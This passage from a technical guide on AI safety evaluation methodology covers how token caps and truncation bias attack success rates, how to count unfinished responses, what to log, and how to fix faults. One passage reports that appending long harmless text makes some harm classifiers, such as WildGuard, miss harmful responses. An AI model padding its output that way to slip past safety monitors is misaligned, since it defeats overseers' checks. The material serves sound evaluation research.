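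Short answers can pick up the most extra text. Under a 512-token cap, a response that should have ended after 80 tokens can continue for another 432, so most of the judge's input would be text that isn't part of the answer. Refusals are often short, so they are particularly vulnerable to this problem.

Trained judges can lose sight of the harmful part when harmless text surrounds it. Eiras and colleagues measured this with 100 responses, half of them harmful, after adding a long harmless passage to the end of each:

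- The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 24%. With a much longer passage it reached 94%.
- WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 100%, and it labelled every one of the 100 responses safe.
- Llama Guard 3 was affected much less, with an increase from 4% to 8%.
- ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful responses than before, 28% instead of 50%.

The results show that the simplified first-harm judge is a poor model of some real classifiers. A harmful passage that WildGuard recognises on its own may no longer determine the label when hundreds of other tokens follow it. The results don't predict the effect of accidental run-on text, because the added passages were deliberate and always harmless, while run-on text can be harmful.

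### Text lost on the judge's side

Even if the model finishes its answer, the judge may not receive all of it. Gao's code passes only the first 512 tokens of each response to the judge, and *SafeStart* clips answers similarly. If the judge receives at most W tokens of the response, it labels only the first min(T, W) tokens, with T and W measured in the same tokens. For the first-harm judge, the formula becomes ASR(T) = P(L ≤ min(T, W)).

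A judge that reads only part of each response can mislead an evaluator who is testing whether the generation cap is high enough. If the judge reads only the first 512 tokens, raising the cap from 512 to 2,048 gives it no additional text. The score stays the same, and the evaluator may conclude that longer responses don't matter. The finish reasons would even show fewer truncated responses, since the models have more room to finish.

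Which part of the input the software drops also matters. Gao's code shortens only the response, so the question that follows it in the judge prompt remains intact. Cutting the whole prompt from the end could remove that question and part of the response. Cutting it from the beginning could remove the original request, an opening refusal or the first harmful passage, but keep a later retraction.

A judge that writes its verdict as text has its own token cap. If the judge is a reasoning model, hidden reasoning can use up the cap before the verdict appears. Leong (2026) measured this failure in models that assign safety scores to inputs (*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*). With a cap of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. The software treated the empty output as a default score, so it did not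 report an error.

Half of o3's scores were valid at a cap of about 46 tokens for harmless inputs and about 117 tokens for harmful inputs altered to mislead a classifier. A cap between those values would lose more than half of the scores for the harmful inputs but fewer than half for the harmless ones. The harmful inputs also differed in length and wording, so Leong could not say which property caused the difference. The exact thresholds may not apply to other judges or instructions.

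The default label determines the direction of the error. Suppose the true ASR is 20%, the judge's valid verdicts are all correct, and it loses half of its verdicts on harmful responses. If the default is "not harmful", the reported ASR falls to 10%. If the default is "harmful", those responses still get the right label, but safe responses with lost verdicts are also labelled harmful. Losing 10% of the verdicts on safe responses would raise the reported ASR to 28%.

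Some truncated verdicts are recoverable. In *ADVERSA* (2026), 2 of about 336 judge calls returned structured output without its closing brace. A fallback parser recovered the numerical scores, and although the judge's explanations were lost, no label changed. The scores were recoverable because the judge had written them before the output was cut off. If the explanation came first, truncation would be more likely to remove the score.

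Gao's judges have to answer "Yes" or "No", and the code reads the first token they generate. This one-word format leaves little to truncate, but it does not suit a judge that has to reason before it answers.

The evaluator can also leave a response unlabelled when the judge gives no usable verdict. Mishra and colleagues removed 56 of 42,000 responses because their judge gave no clear label, which is too few to affect their overall results much. Missing verdicts may be more common for damaged text. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, Gemma-4-31B-it returned completeness scores for only 30 of the 35 truncated responses, while the other four judges scored all 35.

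## How to count responses that did not finish

When the token cap truncates some responses, the evaluator has to decide how to count each one in the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers do this in at least four ways, and the choice can change the ASR by several points even when the responses and the judge's labels stay the same.

In an invented example, an evaluator sends a model 400 prompts. The model finishes 340 responses, and the judge labels 34 of them harmful. The length cap truncates the other 60, and the judge labels 3 of those harmful based on the partial text.

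| Rule for truncated responses | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the text as it stands | (34 + 3) / 400 | 9.25% |
| Count as not harmful | 34 / 400 | 8.5% |
| Drop | 34 / 340 | 10.0% |
| Report bounds | 34 / 400 to (34 + 60) / 400 | 8.5% to 23.5% |

If the developer releases only models with an ASR below 10%, this model passes under the first two rules and fails under the third, and the bounds don't settle whether to release it.

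### Judging the text as it stands

Under this rule, a truncated response keeps the label the judge gives the available text and stays in the denominator. The score is based only on text the model produced, not on assumptions about the missing part.

In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) apply the rule to a medical benchmark in which a user announces a plan to self-treat and then asks follow-up questions. They tested eight models with a cap of 2,000 tokens wherever the provider allowed one, and kept the responses that stopped at the cap. They then repeated their main analyses without those responses, or without the conversations that contained them. This check requires no new responses or labels.

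The drawback is that a judge may label the opening of a response differently from the whole, and the direction of the difference depends on the judge. In the example, the judge labels 5% of the 60 truncated responses harmful, compared with 10% of the finished ones. The labels alone can't show whether the model behaved better on those 60 prompts or the cap removed the harmful passages.

### Counting it as not harmful

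The strict version of this rule scores every truncated response as zero, even if the judge labeled it harmful. In the example, this discards the 3 harmful labels.

A milder version gives a zero only to responses that the judge can't classify. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) uses it for 296 harmful requests under a cap of 256 tokens. If the model gave harmful help before the cutoff, the response still counts as harmful. A response with neither harmful help nor a refusal stays in the denominator but counts as neither, so the refusal rate and the harm rate need not add up to 100%. The remainder is the share of unresolved responses. Readers who saw only an ASR wouldn't know this share and might assume that all the other responses were refusals.

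Capability benchmarks commonly score unfinished answers as zero, which makes sense because half a program doesn't help a user who asked for a working one. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that generates harder coding and mathematics problems from existing benchmarks. When a response reaches the token limit, the system records the truncation and lets the model continue once if it can do so safely. The scoring instructions give truncated responses a score of 0 with an explicit error type and forbid dropping them.

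The error type matters because the system favours problems on which its two reference models score low, so a truncated answer can make a problem look harder than it is. Saving the error type lets a later audit separate zeros caused by truncation from wrong answers. Other failures can have the same effect. In the first round on coding problems, the system's failure analysis found that 121 of 180 combinations of model and task had failed because of output format, not reasoning.

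*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a benchmark of planning decisions. The output cap truncated 92 of GPT-OSS 120B's 4,320 responses. The paper scores all 92 as unsuccessful but describes them as delivery failures, not as evidence of faulty reasoning.

Under the zero rule, a score is the completion rate times the accuracy among completed answers. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work that expresses accuracy this way. In the paper's own experiments, switching reasoning off gave higher accuracy than reasoning under a tight cap in 7 of 12 comparisons, mainly because the cap had left many responses without a readable answer.

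The overall ASR is likewise the completion rate multiplied by the ASR among finished responses. In the example, that is 85% times 10%, or 8.5%. If the model had finished only half as many responses and the ASR among them had stayed at 10%, its overall ASR would have been 4.25%.

Scoring a truncated response as zero is the least favourable assumption in a capability test, so it protects readers from an inflated claim. In a harm benchmark, the same rule is the most favourable assumption, and a model looks safer the less often it finishes. To be equally cautious, a harm benchmark would have to count truncated responses as harmful, which gives 23.5% in the example. That is too harsh for the main score, because it would label a long, harmless answer as harmful just for its length.

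### Dropping it

Evaluators who drop truncated responses don't have to guess how they would have ended, so dropping them can seem neutral. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, excludes every response with the finish reason "length" from its main measures.

But dropping truncated responses also means assuming that, if completed, they would be harmful as often as the finished ones. In the example, the 10.0% equals the ASR of all 400 prompts only if 6 of the 60 truncated responses would be harmful. If more than 6 would be, dropping them understates the ASR, and if fewer would be, it overstates it.

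Let p be the ASR with every response complete. Let h be the share of harmful responses that finish under the cap, and s the share of all other responses that finish. After dropping, the expected score is approximately

ASR (dropped) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·s)

Except when the score is 0% or 100%, this equals p only if h and s are equal. If the cap truncates harmful responses more often than others, h is smaller than s and the score is too low.

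This is likely in a safety evaluation because refusals tend to be shorter than compliant answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a study of how well models keep their safety training, 315 refusals from a model trained on a fixed refusal text averaged 16.95 words. Longer responses also tended to get higher harm scores, both among refusals and across all scored responses.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports truncation rates for Olmo-3-7B, a base model, on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Responses were capped at 1,024 tokens. In one condition, the model refused about 82% of the unsafe prompts and 4% of the safe ones. Fewer than 6% of its responses to the unsafe prompts reached the cap, compared with 19% of its responses to the safe ones. The individual examples fit this pattern, since a refusal took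 43 tokens and an answer to a harmless programming question took 168.

This evidence is indirect because the longer answers were replies to safe prompts. An evaluator needs to compare the lengths of refusals and harmful answers to the same prompts, and those lengths could differ between models.

Refusals also vary in length. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* also trained a model to explain its refusals, which made them substantially longer. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found statistically significant differences in refusal length between several of the demographic groups in its prompts. A low cap could therefore truncate refusals about one group more often than those about another.

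Truncation can give two equally safe models different scores. Suppose two hypothetical models, one concise and one wordy, each receive 200 prompts. If every response could finish, each model would give 40 harmful responses and 160 refusals, an ASR of 20%. All the refusals fit under the cap, but it truncates 4 of the concise model's harmful responses and 24 of the wordy model's. The judge still recognises half of the truncated responses as harmful.

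| Rule | Concise model | Wordy model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the text as it stands | 19.0% | 14.0% |
| Count as not harmful | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| Drop | 18.4% | 9.1% |
| Report bounds | 18.0% to 20.0% | 8.0% to 20.0% |

The wordy model looks safer under the first three rules, and its ASR is about half the concise model's when unfinished responses are dropped. Only the bounds include the true value for both models. The bounds also overlap, so these results don't support ranking the models.

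The bias reverses if a model's refusals are longer than its harmful responses. If all 40 harmful responses finish and the cap truncates 80 of the 160 refusals, dropping the truncated responses gives a harmful response rate of 40/120, or 33.3%. An evaluator therefore can't correct for dropping by always adding a few points.

Dropping unfinished responses also changes which prompts and models remain in the comparison. In *LatentMD*, 12% to 13% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses reached the 7,168-token cap, while none from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 did, so the models' scores came from different samples. A smaller Gemini model lost 803 of 4,179 responses (19.2%), and *LatentMD* left it out of the main analysis.

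Dropping unfinished responses loses more data when a statistical method requires a complete set of answers. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), 5.3% of 3,000 scores were missing, partly because one model, Hermes, reached the cap on 32.4% of its responses. No other model exceeded 0.8%. The largest complete set that kept every test and outcome had only five of the eight models and 62.5% of the data. The study concludes that the answers are not missing at random.

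Excluding responses can leave almost nothing in the denominator. Berriche and colleagues found a cybersecurity task whose scoring code excludes answers it can't parse. Gemma-4 gave 2 parseable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100.0%. Over all 1,000 questions, the same responses score 0.2%. Neither figure is a sensible estimate of the model's ability, because it scored 70.9% after they standardised the evaluation. A cap that left few finished responses could distort an ASR in the same way, although truncation was not the cause here.

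Dropping a few unfinished responses has little effect on results. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 returned empty text with the finish reason "length" in 27 of 1,500 calls. The study compares each item under different conditions, so the researchers removed both halves of every affected pair to keep the same items in both conditions. Removing these pairs did not change the direction or significance of any reported comparison.

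Dropping unfinished responses can bias the sample toward shorter ones, even when the cause is purely technical, such as a lost connection. A connection that can fail at any moment is more likely to fail during a long response than a short one.

### Reporting bounds

Bounds give the lowest and highest ASR that the truncated responses allow. With N prompts, F harmful labels among the finished responses and U truncated responses,

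F/N ≤ ASR ≤ (F + U)/N

The lower bound assumes that every truncated response would be harmless once complete, and the upper bound assumes that every one would be harmful. The difference between them is the truncation rate, which is 15 points in the example. Like the other rules, the bounds assume that the judge labels finished responses correctly.

The judge's criterion can narrow the bounds. If later text can't reverse a harmful label, the 3 truncated responses already labelled harmful will remain harmful, and the lower bound rises to 37/400, or 9.25%. The upper bound stays at 23.5% because the other 57 truncated responses could still turn harmful.

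*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* has such a criterion, since a refusal or warning doesn't cancel usable harmful help elsewhere in the response. Jamil and Schmitt likewise don't let a warning cancel actionable medical guidance. They also count a whole conversation as unsafe once any response is unsafe. Of 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second response, 495 returned to a safe one in the third turn but still count as unsafe.

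A judge may not follow a written criterion. Eiras and colleagues found that adding harmless text made some trained classifiers miss harm, so those judges could label a truncated response harmful but not label the complete response harmful. With such a judge, the lower bound should stay at 8.5% unless a person has checked the 3 responses against the criterion.

Refusal-phrase matching lowers the upper bound instead, because later text can't remove a refusal phrase. The 57 truncated responses labelled not harmful would keep that label. Only the 3 harmful labels could change, so the bounds become 8.5% and 9.25%. The missing text could change this judge's score by at most 0.75 percentage points, but the judge can still be wrong about whether the responses are harmful.

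Bounds don't include sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible prompts. For an ASR of 9.25% on 400 independent prompts, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 points in each direction. With 4,000 prompts it would extend about 0.9 points, but the bounds would be just as wide if the cap still truncated 15% of responses, because those endings would still be missing.

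*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) combines the two kinds of uncertainty. It tests how well models predict people's survey answers and lets the error on every missing answer take any value from zero to one. It then recalculates both bounds on repeated random samples of the 430 people. Of the 270 comparisons, 117 showed a clear difference before this step, and 15 of those no longer did after it.

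Even wide bounds can rule out an explanation. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-OSS often chose the right kind of next step but failed to give usable content with it. To test whether truncation explained the gap, they calculated the content score as if every missing response had been fully correct. The score was still far below the model's accuracy in choosing the step, so truncation could not explain the whole gap.

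The product that Wang and colleagues use to audit truncation can give false comfort. They flag a result if the truncation rate times the gap in pass rates is at least 0.04. In the 400-prompt example, the product is 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.75 points, well below that threshold. It is also exactly the difference between the 10.0% from dropping and the 9.25% from judging the text as it stands. This is always so, because

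ASR (as it stands) − ASR (dropped) = r × (a − b)

where r is the truncation rate, a is the ASR among truncated responses as judged and b is the ASR among finished ones. A small product therefore shows that two of the counting rules nearly agree. Both could still be far from the score for complete responses, which in the example could be as high as 23.5%.

### Matching the rule to the question

If the cap is a real product's limit, it is right to judge the text as it stands, because users receive exactly that text. The ASR in the example is then 9.25%, and no bounds are needed. An empty response counts as not harmful in this case because the user received nothing, but the evaluator should report it separately from refusals. The simulated token budgets in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* follow the same principle for agents.

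This rule also applies when an evaluator sets a fixed token budget to compare models. The evaluator then has to describe the result as behaviour in the first 512 tokens, or whatever the cap was, not as the model's behaviour in general.

If the evaluator wants to know what the model does when it can finish, the truncated responses are missing data, and the saved responses support only the bounds without further assumptions. In the example, the evaluator could report 8.5% to 23.5%, or 9.25% to 23.5% with a judge whose harmful labels are final. To narrow the range further, the evaluator would have to generate the 60 responses again with a higher length limit. For the developer with the 10% threshold, 6 harmful responses among those 60 would be enough to block the release.

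Counting truncated responses as not harmful is a poor way to answer either question, except as the lower bound. Dropping them can be useful as a check on another rule, as in Jamil and Schmitt, or when only a handful of responses failed to finish.

Readers need enough information to apply a different counting rule from the one the evaluator chose. Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state which responses belong in the denominator and how many were invalid. For an ASR, readers can calculate every score in the first table from four counts: prompts, truncated responses, harmful labels among truncated responses, and harmful labels among finished responses.

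## How to detect truncation that raises no error

An evaluator can count truncated responses only if the evaluation saved how each response ended. Zhou and colleagues kept 1,152 responses from four models, and later verified the files against 50 stored checksums and recomputed every score from the saved text. But the original run had not logged its stop events, and they concede that "decoded text cannot recover them".

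*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulation, also left finish reasons and token counts out of its original data release, so nobody can tell from that release how often generation stopped early. The researchers had to rerun the models with finish reasons logged.

### What to log for each response

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Token identifiers, including special tokens | Finding closing tokens that the decoded text omits |
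| Last token | Checking whether the model closed its message |
| Finish reason, exactly as the provider sent it | Identifying caps, filters and errors |
| Matched stop string or stop identifier | Telling a match from a natural end |
| Token count, with reasoning and answer separate | Finding spikes in length and empty answers |
| Token cap that the service accepted | Checking the count against the limit that applied |
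| EOS set and stop strings in force for the call | Interpreting the last token |
| Inference engine and version | Interpreting labels and defaults, which change |

The cap that applied may differ from the one in the configuration file. In the system that Chen and colleagues describe, the script requests the largest safe output and retries once with a lower value if the service rejects the request.

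When software generates responses in batches, it pads the shorter ones, sometimes with the EOS token, so the evaluator should record the last token before the padding starts. Hosted models may not return token identifiers. For example, the sample response in Anthropic's guide contains the text, the stop reason, the matched stop string and the token counts. For these models, the classification has to rely on the stop-reason label.

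For reasoning models, the evaluator should log how many hidden reasoning tokens each response used. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment that gave models a graduate economics exam, points out that a provider's "reasoning" tag is a poor substitute. The tag only shows that a model accepts a reasoning parameter, which almost every current model does.

Verma recommends recording the settings before the run starts, because a record reconstructed later can miss the setting that changed the score. An automatic check should then fail the run if a required field is missing. Verma's sample record includes the token cap but not the stop strings or the EOS set, although the checklist in the same book asks for stop rules. Anyone copying the sample should add both and make the check reject responses that have no finish reason.

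Evaluation tools differ in which details of a model's response they save. Transluce, a research organisation that makes a tool for analysing model transcripts, documents a completion record with fields for the text, tool calls, finish reason, top token probabilities and reasoning. The finish reason may be empty, and the record has no field for the matched stop string or the response's token IDs.

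An evaluator can use two harmless requests to check what the installed version of Inspect, lm-evaluation-harness or any other framework saves. One request caps the output at five tokens, and the other sets a stop string that is certain to match. If the saved log doesn't show which response hit the cap and which matched the string, the evaluator has to add the missing fields before the real run.

### Why the finish reason is not enough

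OpenAI and Google Cloud still define "stop" as either a natural end or a match with a stop string. An evaluator can remove the ambiguity by sending no stop strings, which leaves a natural end as the only documented meaning. If the evaluation must cut responses at a certain string, the evaluator's code can do that after saving the full text.

Anthropic's separate labels avoid this problem. vLLM has a second field that records the matched stop string or token ID, and it is empty if the response ended on the EOS token. For models with several closing tokens, a filled field doesn't always mean the response was cut off. If the evaluator has listed an end-of-turn token as an extra stop token, a natural end puts that token's ID in the field, just as a match on a newline token would put the newline's ID there. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases only by comparing the ID with the model's own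 closing tokens.

The label may also be missing. Google's label is empty while the model is still generating. In a stream from Anthropic, the stop reason is null in the first event and arrives in a later one, so a script that keeps only the first event misses it. In vLLM's record, both fields can be empty.

Labels also change between versions. Besides "stop", "length" and "abort", vLLM 0.17.0 lists "error" and "repetition", which a script written for only the first three would not recognise.

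Software between the evaluator and the provider can rewrite the label that records why generation stopped. NVIDIA's *Enum Finish Reason* describes a layer that converts both OpenAI's "stop" and Anthropic's "end_turn" to "Complete". OpenAI also returns "stop" when the output reaches a stop string, so a response cut off that way would be logged as complete.

A correctly labeled response can still lack a usable answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studied fine-tuned reasoning models and found that Olmo-3-7B often emitted its EOS token before closing the reasoning span. After fine-tuning without reasoning, 55.1% of its responses on GSM8K had unfinished reasoning, but only 0.4% had reached the generation limit. In another result on the same benchmark, 78.9% had unfinished reasoning and none had reached the limit. A check that looks only for the limit would therefore miss nearly all of these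 unfinished responses.

Xu and Chen put responses that end on their own but contain no readable answer in a separate category. These made up 23.8% of the Qwen3-14B test calls they analysed across five configurations. Raising the cap would not directly fix these responses, which is a good reason to count them separately from truncation.

### Classifying each response

If a turn stops for a tool call or a pause ("tool_use" or "pause_turn" at Anthropic), the client has to finish the turn first. The evaluator can then assign the response that closes each turn to one of six classes by applying these steps in order and stopping at the first that fits.

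1. **Error.** The request failed, the connection broke, or the engine returned "error" or "abort". This step comes first because a script may have saved an error message as if the model had written it.
2. **Filter.** The label is "content_filter" at OpenAI, "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" (possible copyright violation) at Google, or "refusal" at Anthropic. Anthropic sends even a refusal with the ordinary success code, HTTP 200.
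3. **Cap.** The label is "length" or its equivalent, including Anthropic's label for a full context window. vLLM's "repetition" can go here as well, since the engine ended the response. If the software gives no label, the evidence is a token count equal to the cap and a last token that is not a closing token.
4. **Stop string.** The label is "stop_sequence", or the log contains a matched string or a stop identifier that is not one of the model's closing tokens.
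5. **Natural end.** The last token is one of the model's own closing tokens. Without token identifiers, the evaluator can accept "end_turn", or "stop" from a call that set no stop strings.
6. **Unknown.** Nothing above fits. The label may be missing, unfamiliar or as vague as Google's "OTHER", or the evidence may conflict, as when the label is "stop" but the last token closes nothing.

The evaluator should keep the original label beside the class. For instance, a "length" label on a response well below its cap suggests that the context window filled up.

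A run-on response needs its own flag because it can fall into several of these classes. The evaluator searches the token identifiers for a closing token before the last position. The search has to use the closing tokens the model was trained on, because the EOS set used in the run may be wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' faulty run of Phi-4-mini, this search would have flagged every response. The search gives a false positive if the log joins several turns of a conversation into one record.

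Evaluation code should classify any stop reason it doesn't recognize as "unknown", and the results should include the number of unknown responses. Anthropic's example code handles particular stop reasons in separate branches, then returns the text for "end_turn" and everything else. That keeps a chat application working, but in an evaluation it would treat every unfamiliar stop reason as a natural end.

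*Wrong and More Confident* uses a simpler rule, treating any call whose stop reason isn't a natural stop as failed and running it again. This suits an exam, where unfinished work can't be marked fairly. In a safety evaluation, the rule would discard cases where a provider's filter intervened, which may be part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Checks on the whole run

The first number to check is the share of responses that reach the token cap. *What Broke & Why* says this check takes three lines of code and recommends it for every evaluation script. However, a raised share does not always mean that the cap cut off useful answers. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), a study of how to route questions between models, 31 of 45,000 responses reached a cap of 65,536 tokens. In 25 of those, the last 4,096 tokens were a shorter sequence repeated exactly, and in four of the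 25 that sequence was a single token.

The researchers found these loops from the token IDs alone, by testing whether at least 95% of the positions in the tail matched a repeating pattern. A repeating tail doesn't prove that the response would never have stopped, because five long responses from the study's 70B model also repeated themselves and then stopped normally.

Comparing the token count with the cap without checking the last token produces another false alarm, because a response that ends naturally on its last permitted token has the same count as a truncated one.

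A histogram of response lengths can reveal limits that the evaluator didn't set. If many responses have exactly the same length and it isn't the configured cap, a default or a provider's limit may be responsible. A full context window causes a spike in the combined length of prompt and response, but not in response length alone, because the space left for the response depends on the length of the prompt. Stop strings usually cause no spike in either histogram.

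Spikes can also have causes other than truncation. A model that refuses with one fixed sentence produces many responses of equal length, but their texts are also identical. Different texts of the same length are stronger evidence of truncation, though the cut may have happened after generation. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, 554 of the 4,128 judged answers (13.4%) were exactly as long as the logging code allowed. The share was 31.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose answers the code had limited to 200 characters. Plotting lengths in both characters and tokens helps identify the source, since a logging limit in characters produces a spike in character counts and a generation cap produces one in token counts.

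Empty answers are easy to count, and the number of tokens used often indicates the cause. If the model used the whole cap, reasoning tokens probably filled it. If Google's filter blocks a streamed response, the content is also empty, but the label is "SAFETY". Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens, no content and the label "end_turn", typically after a tool result. Anthropic explains that the model treats its turn as complete in these cases, so the answer isn't truncated, though the way the evaluator arranged the messages may be at fault.

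Checking for unclosed reasoning spans catches the early stops that the cap check misses, as in the Olmo results. The evaluator should look for the opening and closing markers in the token IDs, because decoding may have removed them from the text. Some templates put the opening marker in the prompt, and a check that doesn't allow for this will miss an unfinished span or report a finished one as malformed.

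Unclosed code blocks, half-finished lists and missing final punctuation are weaker signs of truncation. *LatentMD* finds formatting failures of this sort in responses that did not reach the cap, and an ingredient list has no full stop at the end whether or not a method was supposed to follow. These signs are most useful for choosing which responses to read when no finish reason exists.

Every truncation rate needs to be broken down by model and condition. Zhou and colleagues ran SmolLM2 with its ordinary weights and with weights rebuilt from a compressed version, using the same prompts and a 32-token cap. Responses reached the cap in 5 of 288 cases with the ordinary weights and 25 of 288 with the rebuilt ones. The pooled rate, 5.2%, would have hidden this fivefold difference. Such a difference affects the comparison even if there is no configuration fault, as one condition may make the model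 write more.

Breaking down the cap rate by judge label can reveal that a judge misreads partial text. In the earlier example with 400 prompts, the judge labelled 37 responses harmful, of which 3 were truncated (8%), and 363 not harmful, of which 57 were truncated (16%). If harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, the rate should be higher among the harmful labels. The reverse suggests that the judge may be labelling some harmful answers not harmful because it sees only their harmless openings. Long refusals or long harmless answers could also produce this pattern, so someone has to read a sample of the 57.

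### Tests before a run

Many stopping faults appear on harmless prompts, so an evaluator can find them before collecting any harmful text. The tests should use the same script, chat template, engine and settings as the real run:

- **A long answer with a known last line.** The prompt asks for a lentil soup recipe with ingredients, six numbered steps and two paragraphs on storage, ending with the line "Serve with warm bread." The response should end with that line and count as a natural end.
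- **A one-word answer.** Any text after the word may be a run-on response.
- **A long answer under a cap of 20 tokens.** The log should put it in the cap class.
- **A long answer with a blank line as the stop string.** The log should identify the match.

The last two are deliberate faults that test the detector itself. Chen and colleagues test their automatic scorers similarly, with a correct answer that must pass, a wrong answer that must fail and a malformed answer that must raise a format error.

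The long prompt should elicit whatever the real responses are likely to contain, such as blank lines, code blocks or a list of questions, because a leftover stop string may match any of them. It must also produce answers at least as long as those expected in the real run. A missing last line can be a false alarm if the model ignored the instruction or added a remark at the end. Checking the last token usually shows whether this happened, because a response that ends with the model's own end-of-message token was not cut off.

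*Same question, different history* recommends a brief completion check for each model before any large run. A check that uses harmless prompts won't trigger provider filters, so the evaluator can measure interruptions from those filters only in the real run.

A test that finds no truncation doesn't rule out a low rate of it. If a share p of responses is truncated, the chance of seeing none in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% with n = 100 gives p = 2.95%, so an evaluator who finds no truncation in 100 responses can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. In an evaluation with 400 prompts, a 3% rate would mean 12 truncated responses, enough to change the ASR by up to 3 percentage points. The upper limit is approximately 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 responses with no truncation.

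The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones and that the responses are independent. Ten greedy responses to each of ten prompts don't count as 100 independent responses, because the repeats will be nearly identical.

A small test is much better at finding faults that affect every response than rare ones. A missing closing token like Phi-4-mini's would show up in the first answer. The loops in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* were rare, with 31 cap hits in 45,000 responses, so a test of 100 responses would have had only about a 7% chance of including one.

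Running the whole evaluation twice cannot replace these tests, because two matching scores can come from the same fault. Xu and Chen introduced known defects into an evaluation pipeline one at a time, and a repeat run through the same pipeline reproduced the distortion in 9 of 20 evaluable cases.

### What to report

Verma asks for four length fields beside every accuracy result, and they apply equally to an ASR:

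- the configured maximum number of new tokens
- the distribution of actual lengths, preferably the median and high percentiles
- the share of outputs that reached the cap
- the stopping conditions the engine used

For reasoning models, Verma also wants separate counts of reasoning and answer tokens. These fields would expose most problems with caps but are less reliable for the other faults. If a newline ended every response, or if a model stopped in the middle of its reasoning, the third field would be zero or close to it. A reader might notice the newline in the fourth field or an odd median in the second, but would have to infer the fault from that.

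Reporting counts for all six classes closes most of that gap. The table in *GVS5H* is a useful model for the layout. It counts cap hits, missing code and refusals separately for each model and condition, and gives both the score over all runs and the score over only those that produced code, which was 71.8% for Qwen3.8-27B's single calls. A safety evaluation could publish a similar table with the number of responses and harmful labels in each class, and separate counts of run-on responses and empty answers.

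The report should also state whether the judge's input was truncated. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, the judge's code had been cutting each answer to an undisclosed 500-character limit. The researchers removed the limit and added a check that every judge prompt fits into the judge's context window. They report that 0 of the 4,128 judged answers failed to fit.

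## How to correct the fault and validate the re-run

How a response ended determines which repair it needs and how much work that takes. Berriche and colleagues distinguish between re-scoring and re-generation. Re-scoring reuses the stored responses and changes a later step, such as the judge or the rule for finding an answer. Re-generation produces new responses after a change to an earlier step, such as the prompt or the stopping conditions. Because re-scoring keeps the responses the same, it isolates the effect of the change exactly. After re-generation, the new score also reflects any other differences between the two sets of responses.

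### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Repair | Are the saved responses enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EOS set lacks the model's closing token | Add the token, and cut each saved response at its first closing token | Yes, if the log has the token identifiers |
| EOS set contains a token used in mid-response | Remove the token from the set | No |
| Stop string matches too early | Remove the string, and trim the full text afterwards if necessary | No |
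| Cap too low | Raise the cap | No |
| Judge reads the reasoning along with a finished answer | Remove the reasoning span before judging | Yes |
| Software clips the judge's input | Raise the judge's input limit | Yes |
| Connection fails or client closes it | Send the request again | No |

Re-scoring is enough when the saved response already contains the text the judge needs. A run-on response can be trimmed safely because it contains the whole answer, and the model computed each token of that answer only from the text before it. In Zhou and colleagues' faulty run of Phi-4-mini, the closing token 200020 appears in all 288 responses, so cutting each response there should give the same 62 correct pairs as the repaired run. They could not repair their older archive this way because it holds only decoded text.

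Trimming the old responses leaves the configuration unchanged, so the next run will have the same fault. In Transformers, it may be enough to delete the EOS argument from the generation call, so that generate() uses the model's own list in generation_config.json. If that list is wrong, the evaluator has to list every closing token explicitly.

After removing a stop string and saving the full text, the evaluator can change where the text is cut and re-score it without generating it again. With a reasoning model, the evaluator should delete the reasoning before searching for the stop string. Otherwise the evaluator's own code will cut the text at a newline in the reasoning and lose the answer again.

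### Choosing a higher cap

Verma recommends calibrating the cap on a sample of prompts separate from the main test, so that the evaluator can't pick the cap that gives the most convenient score. The evaluator raises the cap until almost no responses reach it and the score is within a chosen tolerance of the level at which it stops changing. The resulting cap applies to one combination of model, task, prompt format and reasoning mode.

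Both conditions are necessary, because scores can level off while the cap still cuts every response, as they did at the lowest caps in Verma's GSM8K sweep. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the scores, because it can change which cap is enough. In that sweep, 512 tokens would be enough with a tolerance of 2 points, but a tolerance of 1 point would require 1,024. The sample size limits how small the tolerance can be. With 100 prompts, one changed label moves the ASR by a full point, so a tolerance of half a point would be meaningless.

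With greedy decoding, a sweep needs only one run. The evaluator can generate the sample at the highest practical cap, cut the saved token sequences at 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and judge each version. All the versions come from the same outputs, so differences between them are due to length and not to variation between runs. The judge's input limit has to be at least as high as the largest cap in the sweep.

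The sample should include every model and condition in the comparison. *SafeStart* ran models with fewer active expert modules under a 512-token cap. Qwen1.5-MoE reached the cap in 5.6% of responses with its usual four experts active, 9.7% with three, and 10.2% with two. For another model, Ling-lite, the share ranged from 32.3% to 38.0%. A cap calibrated only on the unmodified Qwen model would not suit its reduced versions or Ling-lite. The evaluator can calibrate the cap on the condition with the longest responses and use it for all of them to keep the comparison fair.

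Once nearly all the outputs that still hit the cap are repeating loops, the evaluator can stop raising the cap, count the loops separately and report bounds for the score.

### Three ways to re-run

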